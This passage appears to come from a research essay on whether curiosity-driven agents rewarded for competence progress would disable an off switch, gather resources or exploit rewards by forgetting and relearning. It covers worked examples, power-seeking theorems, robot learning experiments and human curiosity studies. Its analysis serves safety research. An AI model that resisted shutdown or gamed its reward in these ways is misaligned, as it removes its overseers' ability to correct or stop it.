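When B is at 0.70, the arm can finish learning in the two sessions it has. With any discounting, complying would then earn it more reward, because disabling the switch would delay its practice. When B is at 0.90, the reward gives the arm no reason to resist or cooperate, so any small additional reward could determine which it does. If the arm predicted that it might get goal D later, it would also have some incentive to disable the switch in advance. A program that keeps inventing tasks, such as OMNI-EPIC, could maintain that incentive indefinitely.

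Whether any of this matters depends on how far ahead the program looks. In the next table, B starts at 0.30, and only progress within the stated number of sessions counts.

| Sessions the arm looks ahead | Complies | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 7 or more | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Disabling the switch becomes the better choice once the arm looks at least four sessions ahead. If the arm discounts future progress instead of ignoring everything beyond a fixed point, disabling becomes better at a discount factor of about 0.64. Both thresholds would be higher if disabling the switch gained the arm less time or were harder to do.

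The program also needs a model of the world, built in or learned, in which the switch ends its practice. If the model contains no off switch, a long horizon makes no difference to what the arm does.

A bandit that can choose only A, B and C never selects the switch. But suppose the designer's goal space also includes disabling the switch, and the arm's success rate at that rises by 0.20 per session, twice the progress on B. If the program makes 20% of its choices at random and the rest in proportion to progress, as in the earlier example, the arm has about a 58% chance of practising on the switch in any session, compared with 32% for B. The program favours the switch only while the arm is improving at disabling it. By the time that improvement stops, however, the arm can disable the switch reliably, and while it is still improving at B, the random choices will lead it to do so in about one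 session in twenty.

The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose the arm will run for ten sessions whatever it does. It masters B in six, which leaves four. If it spends one of these fetching a box of unfamiliar blocks and the other three learning to stack them, at 0.10 per session, its total progress rises from 0.60 to 0.90. A planner would therefore fetch the box, even while it was still working on B, which doesn't require blocks. But it wouldn't fetch a second box, because it would have no time left to learn from it, and it would never have reason to fetch blocks it had already mastered. An empowerment maximiser would have reason to fetch both boxes if they gave it more possible effects on the world.

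This limit is weaker for resources that speed up learning. A faster computer, or a second arm that practised in parallel, would let the arm learn more in the same time. An arm with a very large set of learnable goals could keep gaining from such resources until those goals ran out.

### Rewards that never run out

The telescoping argument works only for signed progress, in which losses count as negative. Absolute progress, which many of the programs use, doesn't cancel. If the success rate on B falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and then recovers, the total signed progress is zero, but the total absolute progress is 0.40. An arm that planned to maximise absolute progress could therefore earn reward forever by repeatedly forgetting and relearning a skill.

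This changes the result for an arm that has mastered everything. Suppose it can lose or regain 0.10 of competence per session. It earns 0.20 by complying and 0.90 by disabling the switch, so it would resist shutdown even though it had nothing new to learn. It would need a way to forget deliberately, such as training its network on something that overwrote the skill. A reward that counted gains and ignored losses would have the same flaw, since the arm could lose competence without penalty and then earn reward by regaining it.

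MAGELLAN and CURIOUS don't plan their goals ahead, so neither would set out to produce such a cycle. If a planner can predict that practice will restore a skill it is losing, the expected recovery counts as positive signed progress, so it doesn't need absolute progress to return to that skill. A designer who replaced a bandit with a planner should therefore also replace absolute progress with signed progress, though none of the papers recommends this.

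A reward for state entropy also does not shrink as the arm learns. Suppose the arm occupies one state per session, and being switched off counts as a state. If it complies, it spends two of ten sessions in different places and eight switched off, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. If it disables the switch, it spends one session at the switch and nine in different places, for an entropy of 3.32 bits. A planner that maximised state entropy would disable the switch every time, while one that maximised signed progress would lose its reason to do so once it had learned what it could.

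### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known mathematical argument that agents avoid shutdown comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered environments with a limited number of states, in which the agent can see the whole state, and asked what the best possible policy would do for each of the many ways of assigning fixed rewards to states.

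*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the reasoning with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player can die immediately, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these three outcomes. Dying is the best outcome in two of them and a fruit is the best in four, so staying alive is the better choice in twice as many cases.

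Turner and colleagues prove that counts of this kind hold whenever the options that one choice leaves open include a matching copy of those that another leaves open. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. An agent can't leave the state of being switched off, so shutdown allows only one lasting outcome. They prove that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run do best by avoiding shutdown. They also conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources when future rewards count almost as much as present ones.

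They define a state's power as the reward an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted for the discount factor. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move to another state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the state with the higher reward.

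Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that since most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This goes further than the theorems, which count possible reward functions and don't show what any particular one will lead to. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards blindly, but add that a reward that avoids the problem may be hard to specify.

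A reward for progress doesn't fit the theorems as they stand, because it isn't a fixed function of the state. Getting the ball to the far corner may bring a reward of 0.10 now and none next month, even if the table looks the same, because the arm has learned in the meantime. The reward could be made a fixed function by including the arm's competence, and its latest change in competence, in the state. But most rearrangements of that function would no longer reward progress. One of them might reward the arm for having a success rate of 0.40 while the ball was near the edge. A result about most of these functions therefore need not hold for the one that rewards improvement.

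The theorem about shutdown also yields no conclusion about signed progress when the number of goals is limited. Total progress is C_T − C₀, which can't exceed a fixed amount, so the average per step approaches zero however the arm behaves, and complying and resisting are equally good by that measure. The average stays above zero only if the arm can keep finding new things to learn, or if it is rewarded for absolute progress and can keep forgetting and relearning. Neither paper applies the theorems to progress, so this is an extension of their reasoning.

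Turner and Tadepalli show that such counts can hold even when agents aren't optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that leads it to the first set can be rearranged into one that leads it to the second. If each setting that leads to the first set can be matched with n different rearrangements that lead to the second, at least n times as many settings favour the second. They argue that better learning methods tend to be more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

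Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a simple bandit that tries the five possible first moves in the game Montezuma's Revenge, learns their rewards and settles on the best. At least four times as many settings lead it to choose another move as lead it to choose "down". If "down" were the only move that kept the player alive, most settings would therefore lead to the player's death. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability less concerning when it applies only to immediate actions and not to final outcomes.

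Similarly, a bandit that chooses goals by progress may practise a different goal next if the progress values of goals A, B and C are rearranged, but it doesn't compare futures in which the robot arm is on with those in which it is off.

The policy that pursues a chosen goal, by contrast, is retargetable by design. Its reward for a given goal is usually a fixed function of the outcome, and changing the goal changes what it tries to bring about. Suppose there are ten possible goals, each to have the ball in a different place, and someone might switch off the arm before it moves the ball. Switching off the arm leaves the ball where it is, which achieves one goal and prevents the other nine. A sufficiently capable policy that could foresee this would have a reason to keep the arm running for most of its goals, whether a bandit had chosen them by progress, by novelty or at random. Short attempts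 limit this incentive.

### Robots that plan for later progress

Some robots already plan sequences of goals to gain competence. Santucci, Cartoni and colleagues gave a simulated iCub humanoid six spheres to reach and light up (*Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Interdependent Tasks*, 2019). Sphere f would light only if sphere c was already lit, and sphere a would light only if sphere f was. The other spheres didn't depend on each other. After every four attempts, the program switched all the spheres off again.

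The experiment compared two methods of choosing which sphere to practise, C-GRAIL and M-GRAIL. Both received information about which spheres were lit. C-GRAIL kept a running average of the competence gained from each sphere in each situation and used it to choose the next sphere. M-GRAIL used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also gives a choice credit for the rewards it makes possible later.

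The difference matters once the robot has mastered c and f but not a. It makes no further progress on c or f, so C-GRAIL assigns them little value. It picks spheres almost at random and only occasionally creates the conditions for practising a. M-GRAIL passes the expected progress on a back to the steps that lead to it. If practising a would yield 0.10 and the discount factor is 0.9, choosing f when c is lit is worth 0.09, and choosing c when all the spheres are off is worth about 0.08, although the robot has nothing to learn from either. M-GRAIL reached perfect performance after about 975 rounds of four attempts, while C-GRAIL did well on all six spheres only at the very end of the 1,500 rounds.

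The experiment shows that a robot driven only by competence progress can learn to repeat something it has already mastered because doing so makes later progress possible. This weakens the argument that fading rewards leave such a robot with no reason to influence its circumstances. If one of the spheres had kept the robot from being switched off, the same calculation could have given that sphere a value. However, lighting a sphere was one of the robot's assigned goals, so the result isn't an example of resisting shutdown.

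M-GRAIL also would not assign value to options in general. A sphere that only made other mastered spheres available would get no value. Romero and colleagues found this a drawback because once a robot has mastered everything, M-GRAIL's values vanish and the robot can no longer carry out the sequences it has learned, even if a user wants it to.

Romero and colleagues therefore designed H-GRAIL, which separates choosing a goal from learning how to achieve it. A bandit algorithm chooses a goal by competence gain, and a second layer uses Q-learning to find the steps needed. The second layer is rewarded for achieving the chosen goal, not for making progress, so it keeps the sequences it has learned after progress ends. They tested H-GRAIL on a Baxter robot with six buttons, some of which would light only after others. The dependencies changed halfway through 2,000 rounds of eight attempts. The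 robot's competence dropped, so it could make progress again, and it learned new sequences.

H-GRAIL's memory is useful, but it could also preserve control-seeking behaviour. If disabling a switch had once been a useful step towards a goal, the second layer could retain that step. The robot would then repeat it whenever the bandit selected that goal again, even if it had nothing left to learn.

Another comparison by Romero and colleagues shows that a robot can learn preparatory steps even without planning at the level of goals. They combined a bandit with skills that took as input which buttons were lit. To light one of the later buttons, the skill had to learn to press the earlier ones first. The robot learned to do this, but it took longer, needing 300 rounds to reach 90% performance, and it had the most trouble with the last button in the longest chain. Using a bandit therefore rules out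 planning only in the choice of goals, so an engineer would also have to examine what the skills had learned.

Neither team tested whether a robot would resist shutdown. The robot's actions couldn't lengthen the experiment, and regular resets removed any advantage it gained. The agents in the AIBO, joystick and MAGELLAN experiments couldn't prolong their runs either. The incentive follows from the reward and the planning horizon, but none of these experiments shows how a trained robot would respond to it.

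### Curiosity and power-seeking in language models

Measurements of language models offer some indirect evidence about whether curious systems seek power. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models separately on curiosity and power-seeking, among other things. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

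Huang and colleagues measured curiosity by how often the models asked for clarification of ambiguous requests, and how often they chose to explore something unknown in multiple-choice questions where exploring had a safety cost. For power-seeking, they used multiple-choice questions about power in situations with no obvious task. The researchers also had the models plan tasks under increasing pressure and looked for plans to accumulate resources or gain more power for themselves.

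Across 13 models on particular tests, curiosity scores were generally low, while power-seeking scores were intermediate and differed considerably between models. The tests didn't measure whether a model was improving at anything or reward it for improving, and asking for clarification can simply be a sensible response to an unclear request. The scores therefore don't show whether an agent driven by competence progress would seek power.

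Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the average score over five motives, including curiosity and power-seeking, by 18% to 33%. This is at most weak evidence that more planning leads to more control-seeking, because the largest increase was in favouring AI over people, and longer reasoning isn't the same as giving future rewards more weight.

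### An experiment that would decide the matter

Engineers could test the argument by adding an off switch to Santucci and colleagues' simulation. Each run would last two sessions, or ten if the robot spent the first one pressing a button that disabled the switch. The engineers would train the robot beforehand to press this button reliably, so that it could make no further progress at pressing it. A second button would be just as easy to press but would do nothing. They would measure control-seeking by how much more often the robot pressed the working button than the dummy.

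The robot would need many runs to learn what the switch does. Its skills would reset to the same level before each run, but its estimates of which choices were worthwhile would carry over. Rewards from later runs wouldn't count towards the present one. Otherwise, the robot would lose less by being shut down, because the next run would give it another chance to learn.

The experimenters would vary the reward, how far ahead the robot planned, and how much it had left to learn. The formulas give these predictions for ideal agents, assuming the planners look far enough ahead:

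| How the robot chooses what to do | Something left to learn | Everything mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, competence progress | No preference between buttons | No preference between buttons |
| Planner, signed competence progress | Disables the switch | No preference between buttons |
| Planner, absolute progress, able to forget and relearn | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
| Planner, reward for each success | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
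| Planner, state entropy | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |

With the same learning rates as in the off-switch example, the planner with signed progress should begin to disable the switch at a discount factor of about 0.64. Gradually raising the discount factor would show whether the behaviour changes near that point.

In another version, the switch would only pause the robot, which would later resume with its skills intact and the same number of sessions left. The robot would lose no progress from the pause, so the planner with signed progress should leave the switch alone. If the planner disabled the switch anyway, it would be avoiding shutdown for some reason other than to protect its learning.

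For safety, the most useful condition would be to train the planner while it always has something to learn, then test it after it has mastered everything. According to the formula, it should then lose interest in the switch, but it might simply have learned to disable the switch at the start of every run. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward shapes what a network learns without ensuring that the trained agent pursues reward in new situations.

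The argument could also fail in the opposite direction, if a planner with plenty left to learn ignored the switch. The experimenters could check whether it had merely failed to plan by offering it a harmless detour with the same loss and gain in reward, such as lighting a sphere that gave access to six sessions' worth of new progress. If the robot learned to take the detour but still left the switch alone, that would be strong evidence that planning for progress doesn't lead to control-seeking in the way the formula predicts.

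## Competence and the wish for control in people

Roboticists took the idea of rewarding competence from theories about people. People often practise things for no outside reward, and they often dislike losing control. If these two tendencies always went together, that would be some reason to expect both in a similar machine. White's concept of effectance doesn't show whether they do, because a motive to have effects could be a motive to improve or a motive to control. An experiment would have to vary improvement and control separately, and the main experiments on learning progress varied only what people could learn.

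### Adults choosing what to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 382 adults chose among four families of cartoon monsters. After choosing a family, they saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately learned the answer. In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

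Everyone made 15 compulsory guesses about each family and then 250 more about whichever families they chose. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test at the end. They gave the other 186 no aim. Everyone received the same small payment regardless of how well they did.

An IAC robot would soon have moved on from both the easiest family and the random one, but people with no instructions to learn spent 33% of their choices on the easiest family (an even split would be 25%) and 23% on the random one. People told to learn spent 37% of their choices on the random family, more than on any other.

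The evidence for learning progress comes from models that Ten and colleagues fitted to each person's choices:

utility = w₁ × success + w₂ × progress

Success is the share of correct guesses among the last 15 in that family, and progress is the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15. A person is more likely to choose a family with higher utility. Ten and colleagues compared models using a score that penalises extra terms. The model with both success and progress scored best for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others, ahead of models with only one of the two terms.

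Measured progress helps to predict what people choose, but that doesn't mean most people sought it. The average normalised weight on progress was only 0.06 in the group told to learn and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. With averages so close to zero and such a wide spread, many people must have had negative weights, meaning they leaned away from families with high measured progress.

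Success explained the difference between the groups better. People with no instructions gave it an average weight of 0.26, meaning they tended towards what they were good at. For those told to learn, the average was −0.23, so they tended towards what they found hard. The instructions made no detectable difference to the weight on progress. Ten and colleagues also added familiarity, the opposite of novelty, and found that success and progress still mattered. They left familiarity out of the main models because in this task it is only a count of a person's earlier choices, so using it to explain later ones would be circular.

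Following progress was associated with better learning. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty and so spent more time on the random family. But nobody assigned people to these strategies, so the strategies may not explain the difference. Someone who spots rules quickly will master more families and also have more progress to follow.

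### Progress that doesn't show

A person trying combinations on a lock gets closer to opening it with every failure, although their success rate stays at zero. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose goals by this hidden kind of progress. They had 175 university students play 144 rounds of a potion-making game. In each round, the students picked one of six potions, added ingredients in some order, and saw whether the flask filled. Each potion had either 12 or 24 possible recipes, only one of which worked.

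For each unsolved potion, Molinaro and colleagues computed

L = 1 − (different recipes tried) / (possible recipes)

and set L to zero once the student had made the potion. After six different failures on a potion with 12 recipes, L has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while ordinary learning progress is still zero. By their estimate, a model using success and L best described 63% of the students. A version that also took account of how some recipes built on others best described another 22%, and a model using success and ordinary progress only 12%. Students tended to pick potions that they were still failing to make and for which few untried recipes remained.

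The task put ordinary progress at a disadvantage by design, since that measure stays at zero until the first success. More importantly, L measures how near the student is to the answer, not how fast the student is improving. Every new failure on a 12-recipe potion rules out one recipe, whether it is the second attempt or the tenth, so the student gets closer at a constant rate while L keeps falling. People may simply like to complete tasks that are nearly done.

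*Building momentum*, a study of persistence with long-term goals, found a similar pattern in another task. People favoured goals on which they had already advanced, and as a result did worse than a program that based its choices only on what each goal still offered. But a person can make progress towards a goal without getting better at anything. Molinaro and colleagues checked whether students were merely repeating their last choice. Allowing for repetition improved the predictions, but the model with L still performed best.

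Eight of the students, unlike the rest, kept making the few potions they had mastered. They succeeded in 67% of rounds when they chose the potion, and in 46% when the researchers chose it for a final test. Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but an agent rewarded for competence progress would have moved on to other potions.

### What holds an infant's attention

Infants can't follow instructions, so psychologists measure where they look and for how long. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), Poli, Serino and colleagues showed eight-month-olds a shape that appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four places around it. In each sequence, one place was most likely, with a probability of 100%, 80% or 60%. A program that learned ideally from the same sequence calculated how much each appearance should change an observer's expectations.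 If the observer first gives each place a 25% chance and one appearance changes the chances to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the observer has gained about 0.08 bits of information.

The infants' looking depended on this gain, on how surprising the appearance was, and on how predictable the sequence had been. It depended most strongly on the gain, according to *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up of the same infants and others who had done the same task.

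In the follow-up, with a final sample of 60 children, infants again looked longer when there was more to learn (estimated effect 66, standard error [SE] 21). Surprise had no detectable effect (−18, SE 20). Predictability had nearly as large an effect as information gain (−58, SE 20), with infants looking longer in less predictable sequences. Many of the infants came from the first study, so this isn't an independent replication. De Boer and colleagues also tested the children's IQ at three and a half. In their preregistered analysis, they found no linear relation between IQ and infant curiosity, but curiosity accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ in a more flexible model, which they had chosen before analysing the data.

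In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found that infants of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very unpredictable. Ten and colleagues suggest that infants may prefer the middle range because they follow learning progress, and they make none on things that are very easy or impossible. But infants who simply prefer medium difficulty could equally appear to follow progress. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need two sequences that are equally hard at the moment, only one of which is getting easier.

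Infants also don't always learn best in the middle range. In *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, Twomey and Westermann (2017) cite evidence that newborns learned from highly predictable sequences but not from less predictable ones, and that ten-month-olds learned a category when successive pictures differed as much as possible. Their own account relies on novelty relative to what the individual infant already knows. They tested it on a simulated learner, which shows that such a rule can work, but infants may use a different one.

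In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults move freely between environments with noisy but learnable patterns. The adults stayed longer where they were making more progress. Both the progress they expected and the novelty of an environment influenced where they went next.

These studies don't all measure the same thing. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that the learning-progress theory has no agreed formula and that several mechanisms could count as progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that one common formula may guide exploration poorly and that absolute progress would be better. They call for new experiments to distinguish the versions. The choice matters for control because a planner rewarded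 for absolute progress, unlike one rewarded for signed progress, can gain net reward by forgetting and relearning.

People also seem to look ahead. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reviews evidence that curiosity depends partly on whether a person expects further exploration to teach them something. In that respect, people are more like a robot that plans than one that chooses goals with a bandit. The tasks described here show what people choose to learn. But none of them let participants lengthen the session or stop somebody from ending it, so they can't show what people would do to keep learning.

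### Competence and autonomy as separate needs

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats the two motives separately. They propose that people have basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). They also claim that feeling competent sustains intrinsic motivation only if people feel they are acting by their own choice. On this view, a child who plays the violin well under constant orders would lose interest in it, despite getting better.

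Autonomy in this theory means endorsing what one does, not having power over one's surroundings. An orchestral player who gladly follows the conductor has plenty of autonomy but little control. So even if competence motivates people only when they also have autonomy, it wouldn't follow that people who want to improve also want control. For a robot, the closest parallel to wanting autonomy would be objecting to interference with its choices, which is only one form of control-seeking.

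The standard evidence comes from experiments that give people the same positive feedback in different ways. In *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982), Ryan had students solve picture puzzles and gave some of them feedback that put pressure on them, such as telling them they had done as they should. These students showed less interest in the puzzles afterwards than students who were simply told how well they had done. That fits the claim about autonomy. However, pressure from another person may also make people anxious or make the praise less believable, and the experiment didn't vary how much influence the students had over anything.

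Ten and colleagues also interpret their results as support for the theory. They suggest that the people told to learn did well partly because they could still choose their own activities. At the end of the free-choice stage, these people were right 79% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the others. But the study had no group whose activities somebody else chose, so it can't show whether choosing freely helped.

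Lintunen and colleagues make a more basic criticism of how the theory defines competence. They report that texts on the theory from 1985 to 2023 treat the need for competence as a single thing but define it in several ways, often with no method for measuring it. They argue that a theory stated so loosely may not yield rigorously testable predictions.

The looseness is a particular problem here because one of the meanings, effectance, doesn't require any improvement. Suppose a questionnaire asks people whether they feel effective. Someone who has learned a great deal this month might say yes, and so might someone who learned nothing but has a large staff. Even if researchers found that these answers were distinct from feelings of autonomy, they would not have separated the wish to improve from the wish for influence, since both could contribute to the same score. Lintunen and colleagues' formulas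 could help separate the two wishes, but they cover only competence, and comparing it with autonomy would require a formula for autonomy too.

### Choice for its own sake

Animals sometimes prefer to have a choice even when it brings them no extra reward. In *Preference for free choice over forced choice in pigeons* (1980), Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden let pigeons choose between two situations by pecking. Several keys could produce food in one situation and only one key could in the other, but food came on the same schedule in both. The pigeons modestly preferred the situation with several keys. They were already used to pecking keys, so a wish to improve is an unlikely explanation. They may have preferred more keys because an animal in the wild usually does better with a second source of food in case the first fails.

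People show something similar. Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado reported in *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011) that merely expecting to make a choice increased activity in brain regions involved in processing rewards. The options paid the same on average, so participants had no skill to acquire. This brain activity is indirect evidence, and it doesn't show what people would give up to keep choosing.

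These two experiments suggest that animals and people can value choice even when they have nothing to get better at. They don't show that people can value improvement without caring about control. Nor do the mice that Baldassarre and colleagues describe, which learned to produce clicks, because the clicks were both novel and caused by the mice. A comparison with mice that heard the same clicks whatever they did would have shown how much causing the clicks mattered.

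One experiment came close to holding control constant. Caligiore, Mustile and colleagues (2015), in *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, had 24 adults look at a screen with two red discs. A glance at either disc made an image appear. In one condition, the first disc always produced the same blue rectangle and the second produced a picture the person hadn't seen before. In another, both produced the rectangle, but one disc put it in an unpredictable place. New pictures drew people's gaze to the disc that produced them, even among people who hadn't worked out what the discs did, but unpredictable places did not. Both discs responded to every glance, so a wish for influence can't explain the preference. However, the experiment varied novelty, and people didn't improve at anything the researchers measured.

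Choice can also help people learn, which makes the wish for control harder to separate from the wish to learn. Twomey and Westermann mention a study in which 16-month-olds chose between two unfamiliar objects and then watched someone use one of them. The infants imitated the action better if it involved the object they had picked. A person who cared only about learning might therefore try to keep the right to choose, much as a planner might disable a switch to get more practice.

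The monster game could be adapted to test this. Partway through, participants would be offered the chance to let a program choose the family for them, which would let them finish a few minutes sooner. The researchers would first establish that people learn just as much when the program chooses, and would tell participants so. Some would get the offer while they were still improving and others after they had mastered everything they could. People who wanted choice only as a means to learning should accept at either point. If they refused while they were improving but accepted afterwards, the wish for control would depend on the wish to improve. If they refused equally often at both points, the wish for control would look like a separate motive.

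### What people can tell us about machines

Even if such experiments found a strong link between people's eagerness to improve and how hard they fought to stay in charge, the link might have nothing to do with how progress motivates people. Ambition could produce both tendencies, and so could an upbringing in which skilled people got more freedom. Hunger, fear and a reputation to protect also give people reasons to seek control that a robot arm rewarded only for competence progress wouldn't have.

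The reward formula and the planning horizon are better guides to that arm's behaviour than evidence about people. Whether people cling to control while improving or happily give it up, a far-sighted planner would still have an incentive to stay on, and a bandit would gain no reason to cling to control.

Evidence about people is more relevant to machines that copy people. A model trained on human writing could pick up people's attitudes to being interrupted or overruled, much as Cloos and colleagues' island agents picked up bowling. If people absorbed in getting better at something object most strongly to interruption, a model playing such a person might resist it too, even if its training never rewarded progress.
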